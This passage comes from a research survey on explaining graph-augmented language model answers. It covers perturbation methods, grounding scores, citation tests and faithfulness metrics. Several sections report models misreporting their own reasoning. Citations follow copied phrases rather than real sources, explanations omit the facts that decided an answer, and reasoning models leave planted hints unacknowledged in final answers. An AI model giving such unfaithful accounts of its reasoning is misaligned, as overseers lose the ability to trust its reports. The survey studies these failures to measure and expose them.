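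Researchers have also built the explanation into the encoder in other ways. Explanations from the encoders in *B-cos GNNs* (2026) matched known explanations in artificial and chemical graphs better than GNNExplainer's did. But built-in explanations still need testing. *Beyond Topological Self-Explainable GNNs* (2025) calls an explanation faithful when it is both sufficient and necessary, and proves that the smallest explanation of a prediction can fail completely on this measure. One reason is that a graph may contain several causes that are each enough to produce the prediction, so removing the one in the explanation leaves the prediction unchanged.

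A language model can also translate an encoder's vectors into words. In *From Nodes to Narratives*, Baghershahi, Fournier and colleagues (2026) give a language model a graph network's node embeddings and text from the graph, and have it explain the network's prediction in writing. The explanation is easier to read than a list of scores. But it is about the graph network, so it wouldn't cover what a second language model did with the graph token. It is also generated text, so it may be plausible without being faithful.

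### Removing facts and watching the answer

Black-box methods avoid the gap between encoder and answer by measuring changes in the answer itself. Zehtabi Sabeti Moghaddam, Dehghani and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable Knowledge Graph Retrieval-Augmented Generation (KG-RAG) with KG-SMILE*, tested one on GPT-3.5-turbo and a small graph of facts about diabetes. KG-SMILE makes 20 altered copies of the graph, each with some triples removed at random, and runs the question on each copy. It measures how similar each new answer is to the original one, then fits a linear regression:

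similarity = *β*₀ + *β*₁*P*₁ + *β*₂*P*₂ + …

Each *P* represents a change to the graph and is weighted by a coefficient *β*, which estimates how much that change affects the answer. The program then colours the influential parts of the graph more strongly.

Removing several triples at once can expose duplicated evidence that removing one at a time would miss. Suppose a model changes its answer only when two triples are both missing. If researchers try all four combinations and score the answer 1 when it stays the same and 0 when it changes, an ordinary regression gives each triple a coefficient of 0.5. Removing triples can expose duplicates only within the graph, not facts the model has also memorized.

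The researchers report that the regression fit the answers almost perfectly, with errors of around 10⁻¹⁶, which is about the size of a computer's rounding errors. But a regression with as many coefficients as data points can fit any data that closely, and there were only 20 data points, so the fit is weak evidence that the coefficients are right.

They also compared the highlighted nodes with the ones that should matter for ten questions, using AUC, a ranking score where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is no better than guessing. The average was 0.878 with the model's randomness turned off and 0.744 with it on. In another test, they added one triple to the graph and measured how much of the explanation stayed the same. With randomness off, nine of ten explanations didn't change, but the tenth had an overlap of only 0.10 with the original.

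The paper's "faithfulness" score is the correlation between these AUC scores and the accuracy of GPT-3.5-turbo on outside benchmarks. It is 0.933 without randomness and 0.070 with it in the text, but 0.976 and 0.846 in the table. Even if the numbers agreed, they wouldn't measure faithfulness in the sense of reporting what produced the answer. If the model had answered a question from memory, a faithful method would give every triple a low score, and its AUC would fall because it didn't highlight the expected nodes.

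Li, Bladinieres and colleagues (2026), in *XGRAG*, change one component at a time. Their program deletes an entity with all its links, deletes a single link, or replaces an entity's name with a synonym. It then reruns the system and computes:

importance = 1 − similarity between the original answer and the new one

The program divides every score by the largest one for that question, so the most influential component always gets 1, even if deleting it only slightly changes the answer's wording. This makes weak evidence look strong. Users would also need to see the original scores and how much the answer varies between two runs on the same graph.

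Li and colleagues tested XGRAG on questions about stories, with five open models of 4 to 8 billion parameters. Deleting entities gave an F1 score of 0.62, compared with 0.54 for RAG-Ex, an earlier method that deletes words from retrieved text. For these scores, a component counted as correct if its text was similar to the model's own answer, whether or not the model had used that component. For instance, when the answer was that two characters set off to wash clothes, an entity named "Clothes" counted as correct.

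This standard can reward the wrong evidence. For the Kingston question, the triple saying that Bob Marley sang in English resembles the answer "English" at least as much as the triple saying that Kingston is the capital of Jamaica, although only the Kingston triple belongs to a path that supports the answer. An explanation that correctly reported both hops could lose points for including the Kingston triple. The researchers say that relying on similarity may introduce bias, and suggest using human annotations in future.

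One of their results shows how duplicates can hide a component's importance. Their program merges entities with similar names, such as "Watch" and "Gold Watch", before the deletions begin. Without this step, F1 on one story fell from 0.71 to 0.41. However, the story was "Goldilocks and the Three Bears", which a language model probably already knows, and merging entities doesn't affect that knowledge.

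These methods also take more computation than reading scores from M-GNAN, which produces them as it encodes the graph. XGRAG reruns the system for every component it tests, so a subgraph of 200 nodes would need about 200 extra runs.

### The same tests on written paths

A removal test can also be applied to a system that passes text rather than vectors. Balanos, Chasanis and colleagues (2025) applied one in *KGRAG-Ex* to a medical system that turns paths from a knowledge graph into written context and can show users the paths. They removed single entities, single relations or whole triples from each path. Of 128 examples from a set of medical exam questions, removing a triple had the largest effect in 57, removing an entity in 41 and removing a relation in 30.

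One of their examples shows what such a test adds to a readable path. The question described a baby whose lungs were underdeveloped because missing kidneys had led to too little amniotic fluid, and asked whether doctors would classify this as an association, a dysplasia, a sequence or a syndrome. The system retrieved a path linking underdeveloped lungs to low amniotic fluid through persistent pulmonary hypertension, a circulation problem in newborns, and answered "an association". When the researchers removed the middle entity, the model switched to the correct answer, "a sequence". Removing only the second relation had the same effect, but removing the whole second triple did not change the original answer.

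The path was in the graph but had nothing to do with how doctors classify such conditions. A reader with some medical training could have noticed this from the path alone, but would have needed the removal test to see that the path had influenced the answer. The test results should still be interpreted carefully, because deleting an entity leaves a broken line of text that might itself disturb the model. That could be why removing a larger piece had less effect.

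On a system that passes only a vector, developers could use the same test to learn that the entity for pulmonary hypertension had affected the answer. To find out whether it should have, they would need to read the facts around that entity in the graph.

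## Whether the answer comes from the graph or from the model's memory

An answer is *grounded* if the system obtained it from the graph and not from the model's parametric memory. Grounding matters because no path can explain an answer that the model remembered. It is a weaker property than faithfulness, however. If a model takes "English" from the Bob Marley path but the display shows only the path through Jamaica, the answer is grounded, but the display misrepresents how the model reached it.

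### A score based on the program's log

Liu and colleagues, who built CCoR, give the example of a question asking which of the athlete Nate Robinson's teams has the fight song "Bow Down to Washington". CCoR found a chain of relations leading to eight of Robinson's teams, then added the fight song as a condition, which left only the Washington Huskies football team. Think-on-Graph and Plan-on-Graph, a similar system that plans its search and corrects itself along the way, both failed. After 30 or more calls to the model, each stopped using the graph and answered from the model's memory with "University of Washington", which is not a team.

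The *Knowledge Grounded Rate* scores answers by where they came from. An answer gets a weight of 1 if it came entirely from the graph, 0.5 if the graph supplied candidates and the model chose among them from memory, and 0 if the model answered from memory alone. The rate is the average weight. If six answers out of ten came from the graph, two were partly grounded and two came from memory, the rate would be (6 + 1 + 0) ÷ 10 = 0.7. A second score combines the rate with accuracy:

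Faithful-F1 = Knowledge Grounded Rate × F1

The table shows the results on CWQ with GPT-4.1-mini, on a scale from 0 to 100.

| Method | F1 | Knowledge Grounded Rate | Faithful-F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain prompting, no graph | 32.1 | 0 | 0 |
| Think-on-Graph | 41.2 | 30.3 | 12.5 |
| Plan-on-Graph | 42.2 | 37.1 | 15.7 |
| CCoR | 57.8 | 69.1 | 39.9 |

Plain prompting has a rate of 0 by definition, but its F1 was more than half of CCoR's. An accuracy score can therefore include many answers that the model produced without using the graph.

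Grounding can also change a lot while accuracy changes little, so a user who sees only the answers would hardly notice. When Liu and colleagues removed the part of CCoR that checks conditions such as the fight song against the graph, the model had to check them from memory. The rate fell by 19.3 points, but F1 fell by only 5.8. On 500 CWQ questions with explicit conditions, replacing GPT-4.1-mini with the newer GPT-5.4-mini raised the rate from 61.9 to 77.3 but F1 only from 62.3 to 65.1.

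### What the score leaves out

The rate is based on which branch of the program produced each answer. For CCoR, this is good evidence of whether the answer came from the graph, because the result of a completed query is the answer. It is weaker evidence for a system in which a language model receives paths and then generates the answer, since the answer may not depend on them.

The researchers also do not make clear how they classified the answers of such systems. Think-on-Graph's rate on WebQSP was 56.5. It could not have exceeded 50 if they had counted every answer as partly grounded, so they must have counted some as fully grounded, even though a language model wrote all of them. They state that they applied the same criteria to every system, but they define which weight each branch receives only for CCoR.

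Liu and colleagues designed both the metric and the system that scores best on it. The metric gives full marks for completed queries, which are CCoR's main strength. The weight of 0.5 for partly grounded answers is a judgement, and other researchers might have chosen 0.2 or 0.8. Different mixes of outcomes can also produce the same average. CCoR's 69.1 could mean that 69% of its answers came from completed queries and the rest from memory, or that 38% came from completed queries and the rest were partly grounded. CCoR also leads in F1, a standard measure that doesn't depend on the design of this metric.

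Faithful-F1 has a more basic flaw. Because it multiplies two averages, you can't tell from it whether the grounded answers are the correct ones. The table compares two invented sets of ten questions. Each question has one answer, so its F1 is either 1 or 0.

| | Invented set A | Invented set B |
|---|---|---|
| Grounded and correct | 5 | 0 |
| Grounded and wrong | 0 | 5 |
| From memory and correct | 0 | 5 |
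| From memory and wrong | 5 | 0 |
| Knowledge Grounded Rate | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| F1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Faithful-F1 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Weight × F1 for each question, then averaged | 0.5 | 0 |

Every correct answer came from the graph in set A and from memory in set B, where the graph produced only mistakes. Yet Faithful-F1 is the same for both sets. Multiplying the weight by F1 for each question before averaging, as in the last row, would fix this.

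The published averages put limits on that corrected score. On CWQ, it would be between 26.9 (69.1 + 57.8 − 100) and 57.8 for CCoR, and between 0 and 30.3 for Think-on-Graph. These ranges overlap slightly, so the averages don't prove that CCoR gives more answers that are both grounded and correct, although it very probably does.

### Where the correct answers in Paths-over-Graph came from

Tan and colleagues sorted the correct answers from their own system, Paths-over-Graph, by the source of the evidence. (Plan-on-Graph is a different system, though both are abbreviated PoG.) The questions came from CWQ, WebQSP and GrailQA, another benchmark based on Freebase.

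In up to 14% of cases, the paths did not reach the answer and the model completed them from its own knowledge. In up to 9%, the model proposed an answer from memory and the program then found a path to support it. The researchers attribute the remaining cases, which must make up at least 77% on each benchmark, to the graph alone.

Tan and colleagues counted only correct answers, so this figure isn't comparable with the rates for Think-on-Graph and Plan-on-Graph, which look much worse. If the system was wrong more often when it relied on memory, a breakdown of all its answers would show more reliance on memory.

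The "graph alone" category also includes questions that the model could have answered without the graph. GPT-3.5 answered 63.3% of WebQSP questions correctly with no graph, and 93.9% with Paths-over-Graph. If it still answered all of the first group correctly with the graph, about two thirds of the system's correct answers were ones the model could already give. For those questions, the breakdown shows that the prompt contained a sufficient path, but not that the model needed it.

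### Claims that the model labels by source

A program's log records one source for a whole answer. In *KG-TRACES*, Wu, Cai and colleagues (2025) trained a model to label each step of its written reasoning as either coming from the knowledge graph or being the model's own inference. A reader could then see, for example, that "Kingston is the capital of Jamaica" came from the graph and that "Jamaicans speak English" was the model's own inference.

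The model, a 7-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5, learned the tags from examples written by a larger Qwen model. The larger model received each question with its correct answer and some possible paths, then wrote out the reasoning and tagged it. The smaller model therefore learned to imitate another model's labels, and nothing in this training compared those labels with the smaller model's internal processing.

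To test the tags, Wu and colleagues took 150 outputs each from WebQSP and CWQ, all containing both kinds of tag. They removed the tags and gave the text to another language model, GPT6-Sol, along with the question and the paths that the system had received. GPT6-Sol then judged whether the paths supported each claim.

| Tag | Claims | Supported by the paths |
|---|---|---|
| From the graph | 1,745 | 1,414 (81.0%) |
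| Inferred by the model | 814 | 212 (26.0%) |

The tags carry some information, but they are less helpful to a reader who wants to catch unsupported claims. Of the 933 claims that the judge found the paths didn't support, 331, more than a third, had the graph tag. The researchers don't report checking the judge's decisions against human judgments.

Some of the agreement may come from copying, because the system's prompt marks which paths come from the graph. An accurate tag, like a correct citation, shows that a claim matches its source, but not that the model used that source.

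This system clearly relied heavily on the model's memory. For 32.7% of CWQ questions, none of the model's three best relation paths could be followed from the question's entities in the retrieved subgraph. Without any paths, the trained model gave a correct first answer to 56.5% of CWQ questions, compared with 65.6% when it could retrieve paths.

### Evidence that was retrieved but not used

A model may not use the right evidence even when it is retrieved. In *The Reasoning Bottleneck in Graph-RAG*, Zarrinkia, Srinivasan and Thomo (2026) tested KET-RAG, which builds a graph from a collection of documents and retrieves a mix of entity descriptions, relationships and passages. They asked 500 questions from each of three multi-hop benchmarks and checked whether the correct answer appeared in the retrieved material, which was typically about 10,000 tokens long.

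The results below are for Llama-3.3-70B. The last row follows from the others.

| | HotpotQA | MuSiQue | 2WikiMultiHopQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answer was in the retrieved material | 90.8% | 77.2% | 81.0% |
| Accuracy on all questions | 78.0% | 35.2% | 48.8% |
| Accuracy when the answer was in the material | 81.3% | 40.3% | 54.8% |
| Accuracy when it was not | about 46% | about 18% | about 23% |

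On MuSiQue, the model failed on well over half of the questions whose answers were in its input. These failures include refusals, which the researchers counted as errors, as well as wrong answers. On 2WikiMultiHopQA, the model declined to answer 34.8% of the questions and answered 16.4% incorrectly.

Checking only whether the answer appears in the retrieved material can also overstate how well retrieval worked. If "English" appears in the material but nothing connects Kingston with Jamaica, the evidence is incomplete. Zarrinkia and colleagues also checked whether the material contained every entity needed to work out the answer. By this stricter measure, coverage was 88.2% on HotpotQA, 66.0% on MuSiQue and 69.4% on 2WikiMultiHopQA. Failures to use complete evidence still outnumbered failures to retrieve it in five of the six combinations of model and benchmark they examined.

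The last row of the table shows the opposite problem, in which the model answered correctly although the answer didn't appear in its material. The model could have answered many of these questions from memory. Others may involve yes-or-no questions, whose answers needn't appear in the text, or answers that appeared there in different words.

Given the same material, the model was more accurate when the prompt asked it to write the question as a SPARQL query and then trace the query through the facts. Accuracy rose from 35.2% to 43.8% on MuSiQue and from 48.8% to 61.0% on 2WikiMultiHopQA. No database ran the query, though the output might look to a user like a query from CCoR. The language model wrote both the query and its supposed results, so the trace could contain facts from memory or false statements.

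### What models do with false facts

Bi, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Context-DPO*, built a benchmark called ConFiQA that puts false facts in the prompt, as in the example of Dutch as Jamaica's language. They started with paths from the knowledge graph Wikidata, such as this one about an English footballer:

Bobby Moore → country of citizenship → United Kingdom → head of state → Charles III

They then changed one or more of the facts. In one example, the altered text described Moore as American and named Željko Komšić, a Bosnian politician, as president of the United States. A model that relied on the text should have answered "Željko Komšić" when asked who leads Moore's country. The models received the facts as written passages rather than triples.

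The benchmark has three sets of 6,000 questions. The table shows how often two models gave the answer in the altered text and how often the real one.

| | Llama-2-7B: altered answer | Llama-2-7B: real answer | GPT-4o: altered answer | GPT-4o: real answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One hop, changed | 61.5% | 25.6% | 12.1% | 56.7% |
| Several hops, one changed | 45.4% | 26.8% | 8.1% | 48.6% |
| Several hops, all changed | 38.8% | 24.7% | 1.6% | 30.3% |

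GPT-4o, the more capable model, followed the text far less often. But a response that gave the altered answer didn't count as following the text if it also mentioned the real answer or denied the altered one. Some of GPT-4o's apparent failures may therefore have been reasonable objections to an absurd passage.

Overriding graph facts that conflict with the model's memory is often useful, but it is a problem when someone tries to correct a system by editing its graph. A model with outdated knowledge can't distinguish a corrected fact from a false one. If it answers from memory, the display will show the new path beside the old answer.

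More recent models have had similar trouble combining a surprising fact with what they learned in training. Yamin, Ghosal and Wilder (2025), in *Can LLMs Reconcile Knowledge Conflicts in Counterfactual Reasoning?*, gave GPT-4o and the reasoning version of GPT-5 a premise, then asked whether one event causes another. For instance, the premise might be that heavy rain makes deserts expand, and the question whether heavy rain helps cacti grow. The models were right at least 90% of the time when the premise agreed with what they had learned, but accuracy was close to the 50% expected from guessing when the premise contradicted it. A graph-augmented model faces the same task whenever the path supplies one hop and the model must supply the next, as Think-on-Graph did with Anthony Albanese's party.

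Memory can also help without supplying the answer. In *MemoReason*, Tighidet, Mogini and colleagues (2026) replaced the people, places, dates and numbers in 100 Wikipedia passages on famous topics with invented ones. The reasoning needed to answer each question stayed the same, but the models could no longer recognise the subject. All nine models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6, did worse on reasoning questions whose answers had changed, with drops of up to 15.7 percentage points on one type of question. Yet when they got an invented version wrong, they rarely gave the original answer. Familiarity had apparently made the original passages easier to reason about. A score that sorts answers into "graph" and "memory" does not measure this kind of help.

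How much a model relies on memory also depends on its instructions. Canedo (2026), in *The Answer Path and the Grounding Instruction in LLM Question Answering*, gave written triples from Wikidata to six models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. One prompt let the models combine the triples with their own knowledge, and the other told them to use only the facts provided. The table shows average F1, on a scale from 0 to 1, for 125 questions.

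| Triples in the prompt | Own knowledge allowed | Only the provided facts |
|---|---|---|
| From the right part of the graph | 0.627 | 0.579 |
| From an unrelated part | 0.231 | 0.005 |
| None | 0.299 | 0.035 |

When the models could use their own knowledge, they did nearly as well with unrelated triples as with none. A user could then see a correct answer beside facts that had nothing to do with it. The stricter instruction almost eliminated these answers, so it is an easy way to stop a model from silently filling gaps in the graph. It may also reduce accuracy when the right facts are present, but Canedo couldn't measure that effect because the two prompts produced answers in different formats and the scoring was sensitive to format.

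The instruction doesn't settle where an answer came from when the right triples are in the prompt and the model also remembers the fact.

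## Whether changing the evidence changes the answer

A direct way to test whether an answer depends on the evidence is to change the evidence and run the model again. Researchers have corrupted relations, scrambled links, copied phrases from one passage to another and deleted the entities that an answer cited. Deleting cited evidence often changes the answer. But some models have kept nearly all of their accuracy when researchers turned the facts into nonsense, and others have lost most of it when only the cited evidence remained.

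### Replacing true relations with false ones

*Learning to Deceive Knowledge Graph Augmented Models via Targeted Perturbation* (Raman, Chan and colleagues, 2020), an early test, studied two systems, RN and MHGRN, that received the graph as vectors but presented paths as explanations. Each used BERT to turn a question and one possible answer into a vector, and a graph encoder to turn paths from ConceptNet, a graph of everyday knowledge, into a second vector. A classifier scored the answer from both vectors. Attention weights set how much each path counted, and the paths with the highest weights served as the explanation.

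The researchers trained each system on the true graph, froze the system, and then corrupted every link in the graph. In one version, a program gave each link the relation that made the least sense between its two entities. In another, it attached links to the wrong entities. In a third, it deleted all but ten links. In the most elaborate version, a second program learned by trial and error which implausible relations would keep accuracy high.

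The table shows MHGRN's accuracy, in percent, on two sets of multiple-choice questions.

| Graph available during the test | OpenBookQA | CommonsenseQA |
|---|---|---|
| None (a text-only model) | 62.00 | 53.41 |
| True graph | 68.00 | 57.21 |
| False relations chosen by the learning program | 67.70 | 55.52 |
| Least plausible relations | 67.60 | 52.22 |
| Links attached to the wrong entities | 67.00 | 52.22 |
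| All but ten links deleted | 67.60 | 51.00 |
| A vector of zeros instead of the graph's vector | 66.40 | 53.99 |

The graph seemed to add six points on OpenBookQA, but even with the vector of zeros, 4.4 of those points remained. Most of the gain must have come from something other than the facts available during the test, perhaps from how training with a graph encoder changed the rest of the system. Years later, replacing G-Retriever's graph token with a constant gave a similar result.

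CommonsenseQA was more sensitive, possibly because its questions were built from ConceptNet. The simpler corruptions removed the entire gain on this dataset, so MHGRN did use the graph's content. The learning program's false relations preserved about half of the gain, but this is weaker evidence that relations don't matter. The program was rewarded for steering the system towards correct answers, so it may have found relations that look meaningless to people but still carry useful information for the encoder.

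A person reading the path could be misled. One question asked what kind of cards a man chose when he decided not to print them. With the true graph, the top path for "handwritten" was Print → antonym → Handwritten. With the learning program's graph, it was Print → not_desires → Handwritten. A reader would take "antonym" to be the reason for the answer, but accuracy hardly depended on such relation labels in one benchmark and only partly in the other.

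Raman and colleagues also tested systems that recommend films and music, and in some of them the links mattered much more than their names. RippleNet, a film recommender, scored 97.46 on a ranking measure with the true graph and 97.45 with implausible relations. The score fell to 93.42 when the links led to the wrong entities, and to 90.22 when nearly all the links were gone, which was lower than with no graph at all.

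All of these figures are averages. If a corrupted graph turned some right answers wrong and the same number of wrong answers right, accuracy would stay the same even though many answers had changed.

### Links written out as text

In *Can LLMs Effectively Leverage Graph Structural Information through Prompts in Text-Attributed Graphs*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2023) tested whether a language model that reads the graph as words makes more use of the links. They asked GPT-3.5 and Llama-2-7B to sort scientific papers from citation networks into topics. The prompt gave a paper's own text, the titles of papers one or two citations away, and a description of which papers were linked.

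They first deleted the descriptions of the links and left only the titles. GPT-3.5's accuracy barely changed, rising slightly in four of the five prompt formats. The largest change was from 67.3% to 69.1%. The papers it had to sort came from 2023, after the model's training data ended, so it couldn't have memorized their topics.

The researchers then kept the descriptions but rewired the links at random in three ways. On an older set of computer science papers, a graph neural network's accuracy fell from 74.7% to between 59.3% and 68.2%, while GPT-3.5's fell from 71.5% to between 69.0% and 71.4%. Llama-2-7B was just as stable under two of the rewirings. Under the third, which strung a paper's neighbours together in a single chain, it lost about four to six points on two of the three datasets. A chain leaves fewer papers within two links of the target paper, so the model may have lost text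 as well as links.

The words in the prompt did affect accuracy. When the researchers removed neighbouring papers that shared the paper's topic, accuracy fell, and when they removed neighbours on other topics, it rose. Neighbours also helped more when the model had less text to work with. On the older computer science papers, the best prompt with neighbours beat the prompt without them by 1.1 points with titles and abstracts, and by 4.5 points with titles alone. Huang and colleagues conclude that the models process the prompt as a paragraph with helpful keywords and not as a graph.

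In *When Structure Doesn't Help*, Xu, You and Ma (2025) reached a similar conclusion with Vicuna-7B, an open model derived from Llama. They started from LLaGA, which arranges a node's neighbours in a fixed tree and adds vectors that encode each one's position. They compared this with an unordered random sample of neighbours and with no neighbours.

| Input to the language model | Average accuracy, sorting nodes | Average accuracy, predicting links |
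|---|---|---|
| Neighbours in a tree, with position vectors | 69.48% | 81.83% |
| Neighbours in no order | 74.49% | 83.91% |
| The node alone | 75.29% | not tested |

The averages make the neighbours look more harmful than they were. Two of the six datasets account for nearly all of the improvement from using the node alone, and in both, linked nodes usually belong to different categories. On Cora and CiteSeer, where linked papers tend to share a topic, leaving out the neighbours lowered scores by about 2.6 points.

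Raman and colleagues tested whether a system they had already trained used the graph, by altering the graph it was given. Xu and colleagues instead compared systems with different inputs, which tests whether a system needs the structure to do well. A model can use the structure when it is available even if it could do well without it. The comparison also provides only limited evidence about links that a model reads as words, because LLaGA represents position information as vectors.

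Neither study tested reasoning paths. In a citation network every link has the same meaning, and a paper's topic is often obvious from its title. The question about Kingston is harder to answer from a list of nearby words, because "Bob Marley" and "Jamaica" are both near "English" and only one is a country. Still, Tan and colleagues found a similar tolerance in a system that does use paths. Choosing one relation at random from each group of similar links lowered its score by less than three points.

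Balanos and colleagues, whose medical system turns graph paths into written context, tested which parts of a path mattered. Removals near the start of a path were more likely to change the answer than removals near the end. In a second set of 37 examples, removing a whole triple had the largest effect in 23, removing a relation in eight and removing an entity in six. These counts only compare the types of removal. They don't measure how often an answer stayed the same whichever part was removed, which readers would need to know to judge whether a typical path mattered.

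### Citations that follow a few copied words

Some systems have the language model cite its evidence for each statement. Wallat and colleagues call it *post-rationalisation* when a model already has its answer and then finds a source to fit it.

They tested for it with Command R+, a 104-billion-parameter model that Cohere trained to write answers with citations. The model answered real search questions from five Wikipedia passages. The researchers then took a short phrase, such as "Emperor penguin", that the model had supported with a citation, added it to the end of a different passage and ran the question again. A bare phrase is not evidence, so a model that cites what it used should not cite the altered passage.

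Command R+ cited the altered passage in 12% of cases when that passage came from an unrelated question. The rate was 57% when the model had judged the passage relevant but hadn't cited it, and 55% when the model had cited it for something else. These rates leave out the 30% to 37% of reruns in which the original statement didn't reappear.

*Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations* (Khan and Bhuyan, 2026) repeated the test with a much smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, on about 500 questions from each of four datasets. In one case, the model correctly answered that Heath Ledger plays the Joker in *The Dark Knight* and cited a passage about Ledger. Khan and Bhuyan then copied the words "Heath Ledger plays the" to the end of a plot summary of a Batman cartoon. The model gave the same answer but cited the plot summary, although the passage about Ledger was still there.

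They also added a control that the first study lacked. A model might cite the altered passage even without the extra words, so they ran the same prompt with the words taken out and subtracted:

attributable rate = share citing the passage with the copied words − share citing it without them

The table shows the results for one dataset, Natural Questions, which is also the one that Wallat and colleagues used.

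| Passage that received the copied words | Cited with the words | Cited without them | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retrieved, but not cited for any statement | 52 of 371 | 0 of 371 | +14.0 points |
| Taken from an unrelated question | 40 of 371 | 0 of 371 | +10.8 points |
| Already cited for another sentence | 58 of 69 | 69 of 69 | −15.9 points |

The last row, which counts a citation anywhere in the answer, shows why a control is necessary. The model had already cited all 69 passages before anyone altered them, so the raw rate of 84% reflects only how the researchers chose the passages. When they counted only citations attached to the right sentence, the difference was +13.0 points.

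The control in the first row is zero by design, because removing the copied words restores exactly the original prompt, in which the model hadn't cited the passage. The control therefore can't explain why Khan and Bhuyan's 14% is so much lower than the 57% for the same kind of passage in the earlier study.

Part of the gap comes from which answers were counted. Khan and Bhuyan included every rerun, even when the original wording didn't come back. In their control runs, the four words reappeared in 60% to 74% of answers. If they had counted only answers where the words reappeared, and all the moved citations had been in those answers, the 14% would have risen to about 23% at most. Khan and Bhuyan also allowed exactly one citation per sentence, which probably explains some of the gap. Command R+ could attach several sources to one phrase, so it could cite the altered passage and still cite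 the original. With Qwen, the altered passage had to replace the original. The models, the prompts and the choice of words also differed, and neither study can separate these effects.

The rate also varied by dataset: it was 14.0%, 9.1% and 14.8% on three datasets based on Wikipedia, and 2.9% on a fourth drawn from other web pages. The researchers describe the Wikipedia results as roughly one in seven, but the combined rate for those three datasets is 12.9%, closer to one in eight.

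Training models to find correct answers didn't measurably improve how faithfully they cited evidence. Khan and Bhuyan tested three search agents, Search-R1, ReSearch and R-Search. Other teams had built them from the same Qwen model using *reinforcement learning*, a method that rewards a model for good results, in this case mainly correct final answers. None of the agents cited significantly more faithfully than the original model on any dataset, and R-Search was three points worse on the web pages. The experiment could reliably detect only differences of about seven points or more, so a small improvement is still possible. Khan and Bhuyan also gave every model the same five passages and switched off search, the skill the agents had learned.

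Khan and Bhuyan point out that, in some of these results, the model may have cited the altered passage just because it was following instructions. Their prompt told it to answer only from the passages, and the altered passage did contain the words of its answer. They didn't check by hand how often this happened.

A citation that moves also doesn't prove that the answer came from memory. Qwen may have taken its information about Heath Ledger from the right passage and then chosen its citation by matching words. The test shows that the citation is an unreliable record of the source, but not whether the source affected the answer. Wallat and colleagues suggest looking at a model's internal states to find out more. A later study, *How Do LLMs Cite?* (2026), uses their definition and examines how models generate citations internally.

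A system that copies its paths from a search result avoids this failure because it doesn't depend on the model's citations, but the failure can still occur if a system retrieves ten paths and lets the model choose which one to display.

### Reasons that the model leaves out

Like citations, written explanations can leave out facts that influenced the answer. Matton and colleagues, who found that GPT-3.5 never mentioned gender when it preferred women for a nursing job, built a general method for finding such omissions. GPT-4o lists the facts in a question and writes new versions with one fact changed or removed. The model under test answers each version 50 times. The researchers estimate how much each fact changes the answers, count how often the model's explanations mention it, and calculate the correlation between the two.

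A score of 1 means the explanations mention facts in proportion to their influence, and 0 means mentions and influence are unrelated. The table gives the scores for 30 questions of each type, with 90% intervals.

| Model | Questions designed to reveal social bias | Medical exam questions |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.75 (0.42 to 1.00) | 0.50 (0.18 to 0.77) |
| GPT-4o | 0.56 (0.24 to 0.86) | 0.34 (0.05 to 0.65) |
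| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.62 (0.28 to 0.91) | 0.30 (0.01 to 0.59) |

The intervals are too wide to rank the models, but the individual cases are informative. One medical question asked for the best long-term treatment for a 19-year-old woman who had collapsed at cheerleading practice. She was alert when she reached the hospital, insisted that she was fat and refused food. Removing her mental state on arrival from the question changed Claude's answers more than removing any other fact, with an estimated effect of 0.32. Claude's explanations never mentioned her mental state, but they always mentioned her blood pressure and pulse, which had an estimated effect of only 0.07.

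In another case, the explanation cited a real feature of the question but not the one that decided the answer. The three models read about a rich man and a low-income man at a bake sale, one of whom had asked for help with measurements, and had to say who was incompetent. They nearly always replied that this couldn't be determined, and the two GPT models explained that the question was ambiguous. When the researchers removed the references to wealth, the question was just as ambiguous, but the GPT models now often chose the man who had asked for help. The references to wealth had apparently made them cautious, but this was missing from their explanations.

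Newer models write out long reasoning before they answer, but users may see only the answer. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) discusses experiments that plant a hint in the prompt and check whether the model says it used the hint. One keyword analysis found acknowledgments of the hint in 87.5% of the reasoning but only 28.6% of the final answers. The paper also cites a 2025 Anthropic study in which Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1 disclosed some types of hint as little as 25% of the time.

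Measured rates of acknowledgment depend heavily on the judging method. In *Lie to Me* (2026), a Claude Sonnet model judged that reasoning models had acknowledged their hints 69.7% of the time. A second method, which combined text patterns with another language model, gave a rate of 82.6% for the same outputs. The two methods disagreed most about hints that relied on the model's tendency to please the user.

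Other researchers alter the reasoning itself. *Project Ariadne* (Khanzadeh, 2026) had a GPT-4o agent reason in steps, replaced the first step with its opposite and let the agent continue. The final answer stayed essentially the same on 92% of general knowledge questions and 96% of science questions, but on only 20% of mathematics questions. This makes sense because a model can recall a fact but usually has to work out a sum. The exact figures deserve little weight, though, because the paper mentions 500 questions in one place and 30 audited cases in another.

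An unchanged answer doesn't always mean the reasoning was unfaithful, either. Khanzadeh notes that the agent often detected the contradiction in a later step and returned to its original position. If it wrote down that correction, a reader could follow how it reached the answer. *RFEval* (2026) therefore requires that the reasoning and the answer take consistent positions, and that inserting contrary reasoning change the position of at least one of them.

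None of these experiments used paths from a knowledge graph. They are most relevant to systems such as *Reasoning on Graphs*, in which the model writes an explanation of the paths it received.

### What an agent cited and what it only visited

Terrenzi, von Zastrow and Ayvaz (2026), in *Why Neighborhoods Matter*, tested whether the evidence that a graph-exploring system displays is necessary for its answers, and whether it is sufficient. Their system is an *agent*, a language model (here Mistral-Small-4-119B) that decides which tools to use and when to stop. It could search for entities, list their neighbours, read the text attached to them and read summaries of whole regions of the graph. It then submitted an answer with citations. On average, the agent visited about twelve entities and cited two.

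Two other versions had stricter rules. The visited-only version rejected any answer that cited an entity the agent hadn't visited. The evidence-first version made the agent submit its evidence for checking before it could answer. The researchers also tested a simpler system that retrieved part of the graph once and answered from that.

They built a graph of 1,815 entities from the material for 30 multi-hop questions, then excluded the five questions that the model could answer without the graph. For each of the remaining 25, they recorded which entities the system visited and cited, altered the graph based on that record, and ran the system again from the beginning. The table shows the percentage of correct answers. Each question accounts for four percentage points.

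| Change to the graph | Agent | Evidence-first | Visited-only | Single retrieval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 76% | 80% | 72% | 60% |
| Cited entities removed | 36% | 32% | 40% | 28% |
| The same number removed at random | 84% | 76% | 80% | 58.7% |
| Everything except cited entities removed | 68% | 28% | 24% | 48% |
| Uncited entities kept, but their text blocked | 72% | 60% | 64% | 60% |
| Visited but uncited entities removed | 68% | 68% | 60% | 56% |
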